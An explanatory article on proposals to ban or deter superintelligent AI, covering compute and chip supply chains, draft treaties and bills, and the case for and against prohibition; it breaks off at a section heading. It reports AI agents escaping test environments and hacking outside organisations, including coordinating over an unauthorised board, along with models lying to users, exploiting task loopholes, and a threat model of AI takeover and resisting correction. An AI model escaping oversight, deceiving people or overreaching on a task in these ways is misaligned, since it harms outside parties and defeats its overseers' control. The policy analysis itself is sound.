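# Banning and deterring the development of superintelligent AI

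## Superintelligence, the chips it needs and the ways to stop a project

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists, but several large AI companies openly aim to build one. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers, campaigners, legislators and employees of these companies have argued that governments should be able to stop them. Most proposals take one of two forms. In the first, states ban the development of superintelligence, through domestic law or a treaty, and check that everyone complies. In the second, there is no common rule, and each state threatens to disable a rival's project before it succeeds. Both rely on the fact that training a leading model currently takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which very few companies can make.

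### Superintelligence, human-level AI and today's models

Definitions of superintelligence differ in ways that would matter to a court or an inspector. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed deterrence, defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines it as AI that is better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at human level across all cognitive domains, to arrive first. Their treaty would halt development even before AGI, because an AGI that could automate AI research might produce superintelligence within months or a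 few years.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the American legislators Sanders and Casar, sets a lower threshold. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording would include most of what other writers call AGI, and arguably some products already on sale. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Experts who spoke to Information Age for *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* disagreed, one of them because nobody has a stable enough definition to settle the matter.

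Axios reported that GPT-6 Astra can lay out a printed circuit board and, by OpenAI's own assessment, may be able to break into well-protected computer systems through unknown flaws without a person guiding each step. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the evaluation nonprofit METR, found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

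AI also does a growing share of AI research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each day that its human researchers work. At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a METR team estimated that models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even a speed-up at the low end of the range would leave governments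 less time to write a rule and build the means to enforce it.

### Training, inference and compute

A modern AI model consists of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions or more. During training, software runs the model on data and practice problems and adjusts the weights until the results improve. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Most proposed bans would stop the training of more capable models but allow inference on existing ones. Scher and colleagues point out that this works only if training stops before someone has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm simply by running. After that, a government must control inference as well, which takes far more intrusive measures.

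The usual measure of a training run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest figure that the research institute Epoch AI gives for any known run. The Nvidia H100, the industry's usual reference chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training, and in practice perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, training Grok 4 would take about 40,000 years on one H100 and about five months on 100,000 of them working together.

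Training compute for leading language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. OpenAI describes the training run for GPT-6 Astra, which used more than 100,000 chips, as its largest yet. Because compute can be measured and tracks capability fairly well, many proposals set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a training run would require monitoring or be illegal.

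The final training run is only a small part of the work of developing an AI model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs for its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A competitor who learns which of the leader's experiments worked can therefore match the leader for much less money. A rule that covers only large final runs would leave most of the research unrestricted.

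### A large project with few suppliers

AI chips are processors built to do many calculations in parallel, and developers house them by the hundred thousand in data centres. Because chips differ in performance, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same performance. By the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers compared, used about 600,000. OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 capacity for research and training and the other half for inference. The same hardware does both jobs, so an outsider who sees a full data centre cannot tell whether a new model is being trained there.

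Such sites are hard to hide, slow to build and expensive. A chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, so a million of them need about a gigawatt before cooling, which is the output of a large nuclear reactor. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build. The largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Only the governments of rich states and a handful of companies can spend that much.

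Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* traces a supply chain that is narrower still. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses these machines to fabricate nearly all leading-edge AI chips, most of them in Taiwan, from designs by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, its most expensive component. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. TSMC then joins the memory and processor into the finished package. If any one of these firms stopped deliveries, production of advanced chips would soon stall.

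Most plans for stopping a superintelligence project start with this supply chain. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, which states could count and withhold in the nuclear era. The chain offers strong control over future chips but weaker control over existing ones. An embargo on ASML or TSMC would not affect the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had already shipped by late 2025. China can also partly bypass the chain. Huawei, cut off from TSMC by American export controls, builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain, and these made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

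### Algorithmic progress

AI can become more capable through more chips or through algorithmic progress, in which better training methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that this requirement falls threefold each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and calls the evidence shoddy. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the rate might be sixtyfold, based on how fast the least compute used to reach a given level has fallen.

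The spread in these rates strongly affects how long a compute threshold stays effective. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, threefold progress a year would bring it within reach of a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in five years. At tenfold, that would take under two and a half years, and at sixtyfold about sixteen months. A compute threshold therefore loses its effect over time unless governments keep lowering it or also restrict research.

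Epoch AI's analysis gives two reasons why progress under a ban might differ from these trends. First, much of the measured gain probably comes from better data, including synthetic data and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's outputs. Developers behind the frontier could keep making such gains as long as they had access to a stronger model. Second, some innovations help mainly in very large training runs. For example, the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older design grew as researchers used more compute. If much of the progress is of this second type, a cap on training compute would slow the improvement of algorithms too. Nobody has tested this at anything near the scale of a current frontier run.

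### Four ways of dealing with one project

Public debate often conflates licensing, a pause, a prohibition and deterrence, which are quite different. In a hypothetical case, a company in one country has gathered half a million chips at a single site and plans to train a model that it expects to outperform its own scientists at everything they do.

Under a licensing regime, a company applies to a regulator, submits its safety evidence and goes ahead once it meets the conditions. The state assumes that someone can build the system acceptably and checks that this company will. Neither of the main Western arrangements formally worked this way in September 2026. The American framework for reviewing models before release was voluntary and expressly gave the government no power to require approval, and the European Commission could use its powers to evaluate a model only once it was on the market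 (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). The company could have finished its training run under either arrangement.

A pause interrupts a project temporarily. The company keeps its chips, staff and partly trained model, and resumes work when the pause expires or, for example, when a new regulator starts operating. A company can also pause voluntarily, as OpenAI did with its model training in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked other companies.

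Under a prohibition, the company may not train the model, however good its safety plan, and must stop if it has begun. The rule either has no end date or lapses only when stated conditions are met, such as a scientific consensus that the model is safe. If the prohibition is international, foreign inspectors may also want to check how the company is using the half million chips.

Under deterrence, a rival state learns of the site and warns that it will not allow the training run to finish. The company's legal position does not change, and its own government may even be paying for the project. If the work goes on, the rival may corrupt the run with a covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for a world in which the great powers hold one another back in this way. When the threat succeeds, the company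 or its government expects the project to fail and gives up before any sabotage happens.

The four approaches overlap in practice. Sanders and Casar combine three of them: a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal agency is running, and review of models by that agency afterwards. An international ban also needs a way to deal with states that refuse to join, and the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let its members disrupt a project as a last resort. Those members would be enforcing a rule that many states share, whereas under MAIM each state decides for itself when to sabotage a project for its own protection.

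### From the pause letter to the bills of 2026

The modern debate began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading developers stopped. Campaigners published the first draft treaties later that year.

Deterrence entered the discussion in March 2025 with *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by the head of the Center for AI Safety, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. They dismissed voluntary pauses, arguing that governments see AI as a route to military dominance and that no promise by industry would change that.

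On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. This demand was shorter and stronger than its previous one. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was no longer a call for a temporary pause. Scher and colleagues then drafted their treaty to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice.

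On 25 March 2026 Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate that would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law on the dangers of AI. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies later signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories said that no company could slow down alone because of competition. Axios also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials.

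Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their superintelligence ban on 3 September in a press release from Sanders's office. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day. Within the week, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory.

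## Arguments for and against prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only with both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". It gives no end date, names no body to judge whether a consensus exists and includes no means of enforcement. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures.

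The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories. The signatories span an unusual political range, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The list does not include the heads of the leading AI companies or Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. By September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were backing calls to slow AI down, perhaps for self-serving reasons, according to *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026). Slowing AI down is a much weaker demand than the prohibition the statement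 calls for.

The institute also released an American poll in which 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that figure appears to count everyone except the 5% who supported unregulated development. The 64% is therefore the better measure of support for a ban.

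Signatories differ in how they describe their demand. Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Critics such as the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the statement lacked any detail on how to carry it out. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the writer Scott Alexander replied that a public consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

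The argument for such a ban has four premises:

1. Superintelligence built with present methods carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.
2. Lesser measures, such as licensing, safety research or a lead for careful developers, would not reduce that risk enough.
3. A ban would prevent superintelligence or delay it for a long time.
4. The ban would cost less than the harm it averts.

A ban also needs a workable legal definition of what it forbids, which is a separate problem.

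### How present methods could go wrong

Scher and colleagues at MIRI start from the fact that a model's behaviour comes from weights set by training, not from code engineers write line by line, and that nobody can reliably read a goal off those weights or write one into them. Researchers can identify some features inside a model that correlate with particular inputs or outputs, but they cannot say with any certainty why it made a choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training. Models also keep getting better at pursuing goals through long tasks. A developer may therefore end up with a system that very competently pursues a goal the developer neither chose nor knows.

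Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and when nobody can interfere. Scher and colleagues think that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity on purpose, for example to stop people from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Developers now correct most faults after seeing them, but the hardest faults may appear only in systems that are already powerful enough to prevent correction, in which case developers would not get a second attempt.

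Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that developers are not on course to solve this, because easier problems remain unsolved. Users can still word requests so that a model produces material its developer tried to block. Models also lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts. These failures show that training does not reliably produce the behaviour developers want. They do not establish that a far more capable model would have goals incompatible with human survival, and for that claim Scher and colleagues offer what they call general intuitions, not a full defence.

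### Expert estimates of the risk

Nobody can measure the risk in advance, so the debate relies heavily on expert judgement. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave much higher answers than the rest.

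Individual estimates are much further apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun at below 0.01%, Bengio at 20%, Amodei at 10–25%, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky at above 95% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. It lists Hinton at 10–20%, whereas *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50%. Some of these people meant extinction, and others meant a wider range of catastrophes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 models' answers to the survey question, but these don't help settle the disagreement because they may only repeat what people have written.

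Most of these figures also combine the likelihood that someone will build superintelligence with the likelihood that it would be disastrous if they did. A researcher who doubts it will ever be built can give a low estimate and still think it would be extremely dangerous. The case for a ban depends on the second likelihood, which the surveys rarely measure separately.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They note that societies take strict measures, in the nuclear industry and elsewhere, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. By that standard, the survey's median of 5% is unacceptable too.

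### The breakouts of 2026

The debate gained real cases in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) broke out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

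Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models entered outside organisations' systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One incident occurred in January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August or later because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant ones.

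In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security as well as the models' own motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness is close to what MIRI fears, though in much less capable models. The delay in finding the January case also suggests that developers do not always know what their agents have done.

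However, the circumstances of these tests make them weaker evidence about superintelligence. Anthropic's testers had assigned the models hacking exercises and ran them without the safeguards included in released versions. An agent that overreaches on an assigned task is very different from one that plans against humanity. Still, a far more capable agent with the same fault could do great harm without any such plan.

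### Is a ban premature?

LeCun thinks people are trying to control something nobody knows how to build. He wrote that worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI is "like worrying turbojet engine safety in 1920" (quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*). In a post reproduced in Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun*, he added that there should be at least a hint of a design for a system "smarter than a house cat" before anyone urgently works out how to control systems much smarter than people.

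LeCun's argument is partly based on how engineers achieve safety. They could not have made jetliners reliable before the jet engine existed, and they did so afterwards by refining them step by step. He expects AI to follow the same course, with mistakes that hurt some people but do not wipe out humanity.

LeCun thinks superintelligence is possible. In a conversation published as *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he has no doubt that machines will eventually match human intelligence in every domain. But he thinks this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs, because language models lack a proper model of the physical world and do not plan by searching within one. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast it will get there, and LeCun mostly disputes the second kind.

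The evidence on speed is mixed. Scher and colleagues note that some large technology companies credit AI with writing a substantial fraction of their code. This is hard to reconcile with the house-cat remark. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced in their tests, and conclude that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

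Supporters of a ban reply that waiting for certainty is too dangerous. Investigators could study the wreckage of an early jet and improve the next one, but a failed superintelligence may leave nobody to learn from it. Scher and colleagues add that there is no reliable way to predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. Miotti (2026), who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that states can monitor a ban now because advanced AI needs huge data centres, but that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

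The harm a premature ban would do depends on how it is drafted. If superintelligence is decades away, a rule against superintelligence alone would not stop anyone from doing anything they can do now. Scher and colleagues propose a much broader ban, on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. If LeCun is right, their rule would stop much harmless work, possibly including research towards the safer designs he favours.

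### Licensing, a lead and safety research

Many people who accept that the risk is serious prefer a less drastic remedy than prohibition. Licensing appeals to those who want to stop unsafe systems while keeping the benefits of safe ones. Scher and colleagues object that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so a regulator would have no sound test of whether a system is safe. If the regulator then refused every application, licensing would amount to a prohibition.

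A licence that applies only at release would also come too late if a model became dangerous in the laboratory. Lawmakers could close that gap by requiring a licence before training begins. It is unclear whether the European Union's AI Act covers models that escape during testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the EU may nevertheless open formal investigations into the agent incidents as early as December 2026, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

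Others want a careful developer or country to stay ahead, because they believe someone will build superintelligence anyway and want it to be someone who will use the lead to work on safety. Musk has given a similar reason for taking part in the race. But the lead may be too short. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Even Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that slowing development would likely be good if it could be done effectively, and that without global coordination, companies and governments would have to make safety decisions under competitive pressure.

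Some AI companies hope to use AI to do the safety research, which might make a short pause sufficient. Anthropic's alignment team works on this, as did an OpenAI team that the company later disbanded. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan might work if developers were much more cautious than they are now. But they think early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones may be too dangerous to rely on. Developers would also have to trust the research of a system whose goals they could not verify, or find a way to get useful work from one they did not trust.

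A joint international project would end the race to build superintelligence without giving up the technology. Scher and colleagues do not rule out such a project later, but they consider alignment research too immature for anyone to start building superintelligence now, even jointly.

Whether licensing would be enough depends on how large the risk is without it. If licensing halved the risk, someone who had put the chance of disaster at 5% would now put it at 2.5%, and might reasonably prefer that to the burdens of a worldwide ban. Yudkowsky, who thinks disaster is almost certain without such measures, would still put the chance at almost 50%.

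### Institutions and resilience

Kapoor and colleagues reject the assumption that slowing AI's capabilities is the main way to protect society. They expect AI to transform the world, but at a pace limited by how fast people and organisations change. They therefore favour a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and call societal resilience the most neglected. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which makes defences that do not depend on restricting access more valuable.

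Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to treating preservation of the status quo as a goal in itself. They cite the resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Two of them had earlier set out the underlying view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the idea that it is a separate, superintelligent species.

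Scher and colleagues welcome work on resilience but do not think it is enough. Some technologies favour the attacker, and biological weapons may be one of them. Even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, attackers may get the new tools first. For example, it may one day be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but AI could learn to break into them before that work is finished.

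The bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe also affect some users more than others. A company has to wait for clinical trials before it can sell a new drug, but a criminal can use a new weapon without anyone's approval. Organisational delay therefore protects more against sudden economic upheaval than against deliberate attack. Whether it would restrain a superintelligence acting on its own depends on how much such a system could do without people's cooperation, and the two camps disagree most about this.

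### What happens when a ban ends

The Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, doubts that a moratorium would delay anything, because every government and every firm in the computer industry would have to obey it, and each would have a strong incentive to break it. Even if everyone obeyed a ban, it could delay superintelligence by less time than the ban lasted. If research continued and companies kept buying chips for permitted uses, developers could apply several years of accumulated progress to a single training run on the day the ban ended.

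A ban that caps training runs but leaves research alone can delay progress by less than its own length. Suppose that before the ban, training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows fifteenfold. If algorithms keep improving at that rate during a five-year ban, a developer who repeats the largest earlier run when the ban ends will have 3⁵, or 243, times the effective compute. That is about two years of progress at the old rate, all at once. If the developer can also use ten times as many chips, the jump equals nearly three years of progress. The ban would then have delayed progress by only about two years, and the sudden jump would leave less time to notice and correct faults.

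The true jump might be smaller, since a cap on large training runs could slow algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues would also restrict algorithmic research, which would shrink the jump further. They would let governments change the compute thresholds during the agreement, so states could raise the limit in steps and pause at each one.

Existing chips are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues would let them run under monitoring so that people could keep using current AI, and accept that a state that broke the agreement could then move quickly toward superintelligence. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might delay such a state by a decade or more, but would require much greater sacrifices.

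A ban also has to allow research that would make a later attempt to build superintelligence safer. If researchers learn nothing about alignment during the ban, the same danger returns when it ends. Scher and colleagues think a five-year ban might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want an agreement that could last for decades. The conditions for lifting the agreement would then matter as much as its length.

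### The cost of delay

A ban would delay any benefits of superintelligence, which might include cures for diseases that kill people every year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up America's technological lead and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors.

The benefits lost by delaying superintelligence can be compared with the reduction in extinction risk. Roughly 60 million of the world's approximately 8 billion people die each year. Suppose a safe superintelligence would immediately halve that number. A ten-year delay would then result in about 300 million additional deaths. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the delay would prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowered the probability of extinction by 3.75 percentage points (300 million divided by 8 billion). The table gives the break-even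 reduction for other assumptions.

| Length of delay | If superintelligence would prevent 10% of deaths | If it would prevent 50% of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 10 years | 0.75 points | 3.75 points |
| 20 years | 1.5 points | 7.5 points |

At the survey's median risk estimate of 5%, a ten-year delay in the right-hand column would have to remove three quarters of the risk to be worthwhile. At the mean of 16.2%, removing less than a quarter would be enough. At LeCun's estimate of 0.01%, a ban that removed all the risk would save an expected 800,000 lives, but about ten days of delay would cancel that out.

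The right-hand column probably overstates the benefit of going ahead. Kapoor and colleagues point out that clinical trials take years, however fast AI finds new drugs, though they would like to speed the trials up. The Future of Life Institute argues that controllable AI tools for health, energy and education could provide many of the benefits without superintelligence. Only the deaths that such tools could not prevent count against the ban.

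The calculation also leaves out future generations. Anyone who gives much weight to people not yet born will accept a very long delay for a tiny reduction in risk. On the other hand, if superintelligence could extend healthy life by centuries, each death during the delay would be a far greater loss than is assumed in the table.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

The Internet Governance Project warns that an effective pause would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide", meaning information and communications technology in general. It also fears that treating AI as a security threat strengthens the state at the expense of individual freedom. It notes that the American government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and tried for decades to keep strong encryption from civilians.

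Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they consider the alternative worse. They argue that if a private company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from making their rule permanent. They note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control.

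Their comparison is persuasive only if, without a ban, a superintelligence would arrive and obey its owners. If LeCun is right about the timing, a ban would introduce the surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that is still far off.

The surveillance needed to enforce a ban could also grow. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the limit would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years to give the same protection, and ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. To avoid needing to, they would restrict research, which means also monitoring the people with the skills to advance frontier AI,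 whom they estimate to number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

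## What a ban would forbid

A ban on superintelligence has to define it in terms that a court or an inspector can apply before anyone has built it. If the definition fits only a finished superintelligence, the ban would take effect too late, but if it also fits weaker systems, the ban might outlaw software that people use every day.

Drafters can define a ban by what the forbidden system could do, what its developer intends, how much compute its training takes, or which research might lead to it. Sanders and Casar's American bill relies mainly on capability. A British bill adds intent and recklessness. MIRI's draft treaty uses all four criteria, but in practice depends on its compute and research limits.

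### Definitions by capability

Sanders and Casar's summary counts a system as superintelligent if it meets either of two tests. The first is that it matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The second is that it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

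The first test leaves open which humans set the standard and how many tasks make a broad range. A model that translates, programs and drafts contracts better than most adults would meet the test if the standard is an ordinary person, but might not if it is the best specialist in each field. Public descriptions of the bill also use different verbs. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that it covers a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, while Sanders's office used "surpass" in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*. If matching human performance is enough, the bill would forbid human-level AI, but if a system has to exceed it, a company could legally build human-level AI as long as it didn't improve it further.

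Article I of MIRI's treaty obliges each party not to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence". Article II defines this operationally as an AI so superhuman that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This threshold is far higher than the American one, and no experiment could safely show whether a system meets it. Because nobody knows where the point of no return lies, Scher and colleagues also forbid activities that "materially advance toward ASI". Most of the later articles specify those activities.

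The campaign group ControlAI wrote the British bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The definition in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers any AI that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, circumvent, subvert or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not compare AI with human intelligence.

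That is closer to what supporters of a ban fear than a comparison of test scores would be, but "circumvent" sets a low bar. A hacking agent that damages the power grid and evades the police might qualify, though few people would call it superintelligent. It is also unclear whether the system must be able to defeat all four authorities or just one. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, another proposal that Sobel supported, has a narrower definition, which requires that a system can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

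The British government told the House of Lords in January 2026 that the definition of superintelligence was still debated, according to Westminster Brief. In Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), Lord Tarassenko recommends a scale from Google DeepMind with five levels, the lowest corresponding to an unskilled person. A scale like this would at least specify which humans a model is compared with, but examiners could apply it only after the model was trained.

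### Intent and recklessness

A rule against intending to build superintelligence can let the authorities act long before a project succeeds. But a company that now openly aims at superintelligence could continue the same work after a ban and claim to be building a better programming assistant.

ControlAI's bill would make reckless as well as deliberate development of superintelligence a crime. It lists four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the model can use it without meaningful human direction. The bill treats anyone who deliberately works to materially improve a precursor skill as facilitating superintelligence. If the improvement is accidental, a court presumes that there was a substantial risk, and the developer is guilty if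 a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have gone ahead.

These rules cover a lot of ordinary work. A security firm might train a model to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, so that the clients can fix the weaknesses. A criminal could use the same skill, and good intentions are no defence under the bill. An agent that can run an online shop unaided is also better at acquiring money.

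Scher and colleagues presume intent. Under their treaty, any unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits on training counts as an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the developer says. Inspectors would have to prove only that a training run was too large, which is much easier than proving what the developer intended.

### Would the American bill outlaw AI already in use?

Sanders and Casar would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason in November 2026, objects that AI with such traits is already in use.

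The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six traits. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. In their press release, the sponsors claimed that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw what the leading laboratories develop today.

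At the bill's launch, Casar said that it would not pause all AI systems, but that doesn't answer an objection about the most advanced ones. A better reply is that the sponsors want the bill to cover these models. They consider the traits dangerous now, and a ban that applied only to finished superintelligence would be useless. According to their summary, a new federal agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, so a developer might be able to make an existing model legal without destroying it.

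This reply defends the policy, but Schlangen is still right about the wording. Most chatbots can deceive someone, and a model that runs routine experiments has already automated some research. Since the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent, developers would need to know much more precisely what is illegal. ControlAI's bill has a more precise test for research, which is met only if AI acts with "material autonomy", meaning the AI shapes the aims, designs or methods of the work and no person has approved them before each important stage.

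### Thresholds for training and for chips

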